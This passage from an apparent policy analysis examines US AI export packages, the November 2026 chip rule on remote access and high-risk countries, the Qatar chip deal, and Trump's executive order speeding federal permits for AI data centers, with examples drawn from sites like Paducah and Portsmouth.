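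The program's defenders have a better argument in markets that companies neglect. If an American group beats a Chinese bid for a contract in a country where none of its members had done business, and uses a federal loan that private banks would not have matched, it very likely would not have won without the program. The Commerce Department could settle much of this dispute by publishing, for each deal, who the competitors were and what federal help the winner used.

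### The November chip rule

The third claim, that wide export is compatible with security, was already part of the order, which requires every package to comply with export controls. IAPS thought full-stack packages might even make exports safer, because a buyer has less chance to divert or misuse American chips that run only American models for applications agreed in advance. But it also noted that companies rarely build data centers for a fixed list of applications, because AI has so many uses. The on-demand phase weakens the safety argument further by allowing sales of hardware without the American models.

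On November 15, 2026, the day before Commerce named the 33 packages, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced tighter controls on the chips inside them. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, makes two changes that matter most for the program.

One rule closes a gap in the controls on China. Chinese companies already could not receive advanced American chips without a license, but they could rent time on such chips in other countries. Exporters now need a license to send the chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already serve such customers must get a license within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender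 systems, which online shops and social networks use to suggest products and posts.

The other change requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. Companies with their headquarters or a parent company in the United States do not need this license if they meet reporting requirements.

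Suppose a consortium wants to sell a package in Malaysia. If an American cloud company will own the chips, it can ship them without the new license and file its reports. If a Malaysian company wants to own them, the exporter has to apply for a license and may be refused. Regardless of who owns the data center, the exporter needs a license to ship chips there if it knows the data center will rent a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese company.

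The rule makes selection more valuable to some companies and of little use to others. IAPS had predicted that the program would appeal most to companies selling to countries where they need a license, because faster licensing is one of the best benefits it can offer. There are now five more such countries. But any American-headquartered company can use the exemption, whether or not Commerce selected its package, so a large cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia gains little from priority licensing. Priority also doesn't add staff to process applications, and the new rule will generate more of them.

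The two policies have different authors as well as different aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and it reads like the bureau is trying to distance itself from the rule.

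The rule's timing may explain part of the friction. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that an associate of Huang's at the Chinese company Megaspeed helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

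The rule also formally repeals Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, and replaces it with a narrower requirement that applies in practice. Because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, it could have driven buyers toward Chinese suppliers, as Trump charged in his speech, only by making them nervous. Earlier license requirements, however, did affect countries such as Saudi Arabia.

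### Qatar's chips

A week after naming the packages, Commerce announced a much more concrete deal. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will license the shipment of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets rules for physical and remote access to the chips and requires operators to check who their customers are.

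Commerce does not link this deal to the exports program. Its announcement does not mention the program or any of the 33 packages, and it covers chips rather than all five layers. Commerce presents the deal as a successor to Trump's May 2025 economic agreement with Qatar, which predates the order. The chips can be exported because the government agreed to license them, so officials clearly changed what gets exported, but they did it with licensing power they had before the order rather than with advocacy or loans.

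### What buyers have to fear

Two thirds of Qatar's allowance is for data centers run by American companies, and the exemption in the chip rule also favors American ownership in Southeast Asia and Brazil. This is safer for the US government, which can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones, but it means buyers rent technology they might have preferred to own.

Full-stack packages can deepen that dependence. A country that buys one commits to American models and applications as well as American hardware, which IAPS considers an advantage for the United States. IAPS also sees a tension with the administration's wish for allies to build on American technology, because a country that buys everything from chips to applications has little left to build.

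The chip rule gives buyers a reason to worry. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on an American package would have a lot to lose in such a dispute, even if someone else owned the data center that broke the rule.

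A Chinese package would make the same government dependent on Beijing, which is a good reason to choose the American package over the Chinese one but a weaker reason to buy a full stack from anyone. Countries that want to keep some control can use the on-demand phase to buy only the layers they lack, or ask for a National Champion package built around a company of their own. The second option needs the approval of the US commerce secretary, who must find that the foreign company's participation serves the American national interest.

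## The order on data center permits

Trump issued Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), to speed up the construction of large AI data centers. He told agencies to shorten their environmental reviews, ease pollution rules that slow construction, and offer federal land to developers. The power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that data centers depend on can get the same help.

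### What counts as a Qualifying Project

A "Data Center Project" is a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new electrical load for training or running AI models, for simulation, or for generating synthetic data. That much power would supply about 75,000 homes, by the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A "Covered Component Project" is supporting infrastructure, or a factory that makes parts for it. Either kind becomes a Qualifying Project, and so gets the order's benefits, in one of four ways:

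- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the secretary of commerce
- it adds more than 100 MW of electrical load
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

Any data center that meets the order's definition of a Data Center Project adds more than 100 MW, so it qualifies automatically. The other ways to qualify matter mostly for supporting projects. The order sets no criteria for designation, so a cabinet secretary could designate a single substation. But no secretary could designate a 60 MW data center, because it would be too small to count as a Data Center Project.

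The energy equipment on Trump's list is for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, plus "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources", meaning plants that can run steadily and on demand. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Watt's Next?*, reads this as excluding wind and solar, but says they will also benefit from new transmission lines.

Trump also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed on January 14, 2025. Biden's order had also offered federal land to AI developers, but with more conditions. Developers had to cover their own costs, supply enough new clean power to match their data centers' use, and meet labor and security standards. Trump kept the leasing of federal land but dropped the clean-power requirement.

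### The tools

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as granting a large permit or lease. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the detailed study for a class of actions that normally do little harm, though the developer still needs the permit. The order gave agencies ten days to tell the White House's Council on Environmental Quality which of their existing exclusions could help data centers, and it directed the council to coordinate new ones.

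NEPA already exempts federal financial aid from environmental review when the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. Trump's order requires agencies to presume that they lack such control if their aid covers less than 50% of a project's cost. That threshold comes from the order, not NEPA, and a court could decide that an agency paying a smaller share still had enough control to require a review.

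FAST-41, a program named after part of a 2015 transportation law, coordinates the agencies that review large projects. A "transparency project" gets a public schedule on a federal dashboard. A "covered project" also gets a comprehensive timetable that the agencies must manage together. Neither status changes the standards for granting a permit.

Trump told agencies to consult wildlife officials once about how the next ten years of common construction work could affect endangered species, instead of separately for each project. The consultation begins when the Interior and Energy departments identify sites, so it mainly helps projects on federal land. Trump gave the Army 180 days to consider whether data centers needed a nationwide permit, a general approval for work that does little damage to streams and wetlands. He told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its rules and find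 polluted sites that developers could reuse, and he told the military to lease out suitable land on its bases. The Commerce Department was to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants and agreements to buy a project's output.

### A 300-megawatt example

A hypothetical company wants to build a 300 MW AI data center on private land that includes a small wetland. It will run its own gas turbines, use the local grid as a backup, and borrow 30% of the cost from a federal agency. The project's size alone qualifies it under the order. The division of authority below mostly follows the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a permitting guide written for Congress.

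| Approval | Who decides | What the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental review of the loan | The lending agency | The agency presumes that it owes no NEPA review |
| Filling the wetland | The Army Corps of Engineers, with a state water-quality certification | The developer may be able to use a nationwide permit |
| Air permits for the turbines | Usually the state | EPA can revise the federal rules that states apply |
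| Gas pipeline | The state, or federal energy regulators for an interstate line | Agencies could coordinate the schedule for an interstate line |
| Siting the power plant | The state | Nothing |
| Connecting to the grid | The local utility or grid operator | Nothing |
| Zoning | The county or city | Nothing |

The order helps this developer most with the loan. If the loan covered 60% of the cost, the presumption would no longer apply. Even at 30%, NEPA could apply because of the wetland. Nationwide permits for commercial development generally cap the loss of wetland at half an acre, and a developer who needs to fill more has to get an individual permit, which is itself a federal action.

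If the developer moves the buildings to avoid the wetland and gets gas from a pipeline within the state, it may not need any federal permits. There would then be no federal permits to schedule under FAST-41, but the county could still refuse to rezone the land.

### Federal sites

The Energy Department has gone furthest in offering land. The day after Trump signed the order, it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It had already published a list of 16 sites in April 2025. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that the department requested proposals for three of the four in September, with Paducah to follow.

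In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced its partners at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt (GW) campus and NextEra Energy will build the power supply, at a private cost of more than $100 billion. Kentucky's utility regulators still had to approve the power agreement, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031.

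Savannah River was at an earlier stage. The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center, which would be powered first by gas turbines and later by nuclear energy. The agency said the selection was not a final lease award (NNSA, 2026).

The department solicited proposals for two tracts at Oak Ridge, then rejected them all, at least for now. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that officials wanted to focus on completing and signing the leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, in Ohio. The decision came in August 2026, 13 months after the order, and suggests that staff capacity limited how fast the department could lease land.

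The largest project is now at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, which was not among the original four sites. The planned 10 GW complex would sit on federal and neighboring private land and be more than five times the size of Paducah's. The developer is SB Energy, owned by Japan's SoftBank, and OpenAI plans to lease most of the campus (Forster 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). Construction is planned to take six years (Shillcock 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*).

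The permits for SB Energy's project, the largest on the federal fast track, were still incomplete in late November. The project was waiting for Ohio to act on its application for a water-quality certification. Salley (2026), in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*, quotes the state environmental agency's November 20 comments on the application, which warned that pumping groundwater near the old plant could draw plumes of an industrial solvent off the federal site. Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps generally cannot permit work in protected waters until the state certifies the project or waives its right to do so.

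The military and the Interior Department also have land to offer. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on unused land at five bases, an early step that comes well before any lease is signed. Interior's role is clearer in energy. Fervo Energy needed the department's approval to drill on federal land for a geothermal plant in Utah that will supply Google, but the companies announced the project in 2024, a year before the order.

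### New rules and faster schedules

The Army Corps finished its work on time, reissuing 56 nationwide permits and adding one in January 2026 (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains in *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026) that data centers are now explicitly eligible. The new permit is for fish passage, so data centers did not get one of their own. The Corps had proposed the package in June 2025, a month before Trump signed the order, so the order was only partly responsible for it.

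EPA's main proposal would change New Source Review, the Clean Air Act program that requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of pollution. The current rule bars permanent work on an emitting unit, including foundations and underground pipes, until the company has the permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026). In May, EPA (2026) proposed letting companies build parts that emit nothing, such as certain cement pads, wiring and piping, while they wait. The developer of the 300 MW center could pour some concrete earlier but would still need the permit before installing the turbines.

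EPA has also encouraged its regional offices to review operating permits faster. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* notes that this can have only a limited effect. By law, the public's 60-day period to petition against a permit starts only after EPA's full 45-day review window, even if EPA finishes early.

EPA missed its January 19, 2026 deadline for guidance on using polluted land for data centers. The guidance was still overdue on January 28, when Borst (2026) wrote *EPA overdue on plan to use polluted land for data centers*. EPA's *Guidance on the Redevelopment of Superfund and Brownfield Sites* (2026) contains selection criteria and a guide to existing tools, such as an online map. A 100 MW campus typically needs at least 100 acres, and steep slopes rule a site out. Trump had told EPA to identify sites for developers, but the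 guidance mostly leaves that to them. Speed is also an odd reason to choose such land, because cleanup usually takes three to five years for brownfields (land with possible contamination) and longer for Superfund sites, which fall under the federal cleanup program, according to an opinion piece in The Hill written from EPA's side.

The Permitting Council, which runs FAST-41, admitted its first data center project to the program in April 2026, an expansion of the QTS campus in Richmond, Virginia. Four buildings there were already running, and two more needed federal permits. QTS expects to start building by January 2028, according to the Permitting Council (2026). The council admitted Portsmouth in June, according to its announcement *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). Admission to the program did not give either project a permit.

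The Commerce Department's most visible contribution is also at Portsmouth, where it is a partner. In October, a senior Energy Department official in Cincinnati promoted the site's $33 billion energy investment, according to Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. The money comes from investments that Japan promised in a trade deal, not from the loans and grants Trump listed in the order.

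### Are federal permits the bottleneck?

Federal rules probably don't hold back most data centers, though Trump issued the order on the premise that they do. The Congressional Research Service found that state and local governments largely decide where data centers are built, and that no single federal requirement applies to every project. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, with over 660 in November 2025. Its environmental agency listed 184 air permits for data centers, and the vast majority of those it had issued were for diesel backup generators.

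The Congressional Research Service says access to reliable power may be the main physical limit on data center expansion. It cites PPL, a Pennsylvania utility with 13 GW of data center projects in advanced planning. If all of them come online, PPL expects to be 6 GW short of generation within five or six years. Faster permits for the data centers would only make that shortage come sooner.

Equipment is scarce too. In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency said that delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting growth. Trump's order could help a little, since a factory that makes transformers or turbines can be a Qualifying Project, but building a new factory and filling its first orders takes years.

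On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction, and Trump's order does not override any of them. Anderson and Roane counties, around Oak Ridge, had already adopted two-year moratoriums, though these do not apply inside the city.

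The premise holds better for some projects. The Richmond expansion needed federal permits, as does a new nuclear plant or an interstate gas pipeline. Air rules also matter more as developers build their own power plants. Some developers said this was faster than waiting for a utility, according to sources cited by the Congressional Research Service, but installing turbines requires a larger air permit. EPA's proposal could therefore save time for the developers in the greatest hurry.

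### Support and objections

Industry liked the order and soon asked for further streamlining. *America's AI Action Plan*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, welcomed a shift from a fragmented process to a federally coordinated one. Ryan Hunter, the chief operations officer of QTS, praised FAST-41 for making agencies commit staff and prioritize timelines. By May 2026, AI data center lobbyists were urging the Army Corps to widen its streamlined permits, according to *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits* (Willson, 2026).

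The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objects to those same permits. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* calls the change a "new shortcut for data centers" and says that general permits let companies destroy protected waters with minimal oversight. The Corps can answer that the law limits such permits to work with minimal effects, individually and in total. It is fair to ask whether officials can judge the total effects of thousands of projects in advance, though this concern applied to general permits before data centers were added.

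NRDC submitted the *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) on EPA's construction proposal. The danger is that a state will find it hard to refuse an air pollution permit after a company has spent millions on foundations. In EPA's defense, Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) notes that the requirements for polluting equipment would stay the same. A company that builds early also risks its own money. That reply is correct about the law, but state officials would still be under pressure to approve a permit for a half-built site.

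*Data Centers and Air Quality*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also mentions ongoing litigation over turbine use. Lawsuits like these are more likely than a challenge to the order itself to limit the buildout.

The order addresses water quality but not how much water data centers consume, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. By EPA's estimate, cooling may take millions of gallons per megawatt each year, so the 300 MW center could need several hundred million gallons. EPA relaunched a water-reuse plan in April 2026, and EPA's site guidance suggests cooling data centers with treated groundwater from cleanups. This could work where a treatment system already pumps the water out, but a developer should not simply drill new wells nearby, given the Ohio agency's warning about the plumes.

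The National Wildlife Federation's *EPA Should Put Communities First, AI Data Servers Second* (2025) raises a related concern about polluted land where the contamination is contained rather than removed. It accepts that reusing damaged land can spare farms and forests, but argues that the effect on residents depends on the details of each site. EPA warns in its guidance that construction can disturb capped soil and spread contaminants. At Paducah, the Energy Department expects its cleanup to last until 2065, 34 years after the data center is due to be finished. Salley reports that at Portsmouth some of the government's air monitors and six of its groundwater wells are now on the developer's land, and that the department needs the developer's permission to keep them there.

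Higher household electricity bills are another common complaint about data centers. The administration has responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which developers are supposed to cover their own power needs. The Energy Department says Paducah will have electricity to spare for the region, but the margin is thin because the campus needs 1.8 GW and the gas plant will generate 2 GW. The department also counts 2.6 GW of batteries, which can help at peak times but do not generate electricity. Savannah River's plan is more convincing, with about 2 GW of generation for a 1 GW data center.

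The order also gives residents fewer chances to be heard. When an agency uses a categorical exclusion, or decides that a loan needs no review, the public usually loses a study it could have commented on. FAST-41 partly makes up for this with published schedules, which show when a decision will come but give residents no additional say in it. Building on federal land may reduce local influence further. A report quoted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) says officials are using such land partly to "overcome growing local opposition".

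Some communities want these projects. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said state and local officials strongly supported the one at Paducah. *Understanding EPA’s Reuse Considerations for Data Centers on Brownfield and Superfund Sites* (Jordan, 2026) presents reuse to city leaders as another way to revive contaminated land. Most of the jobs are temporary, though. The Energy Department expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah.
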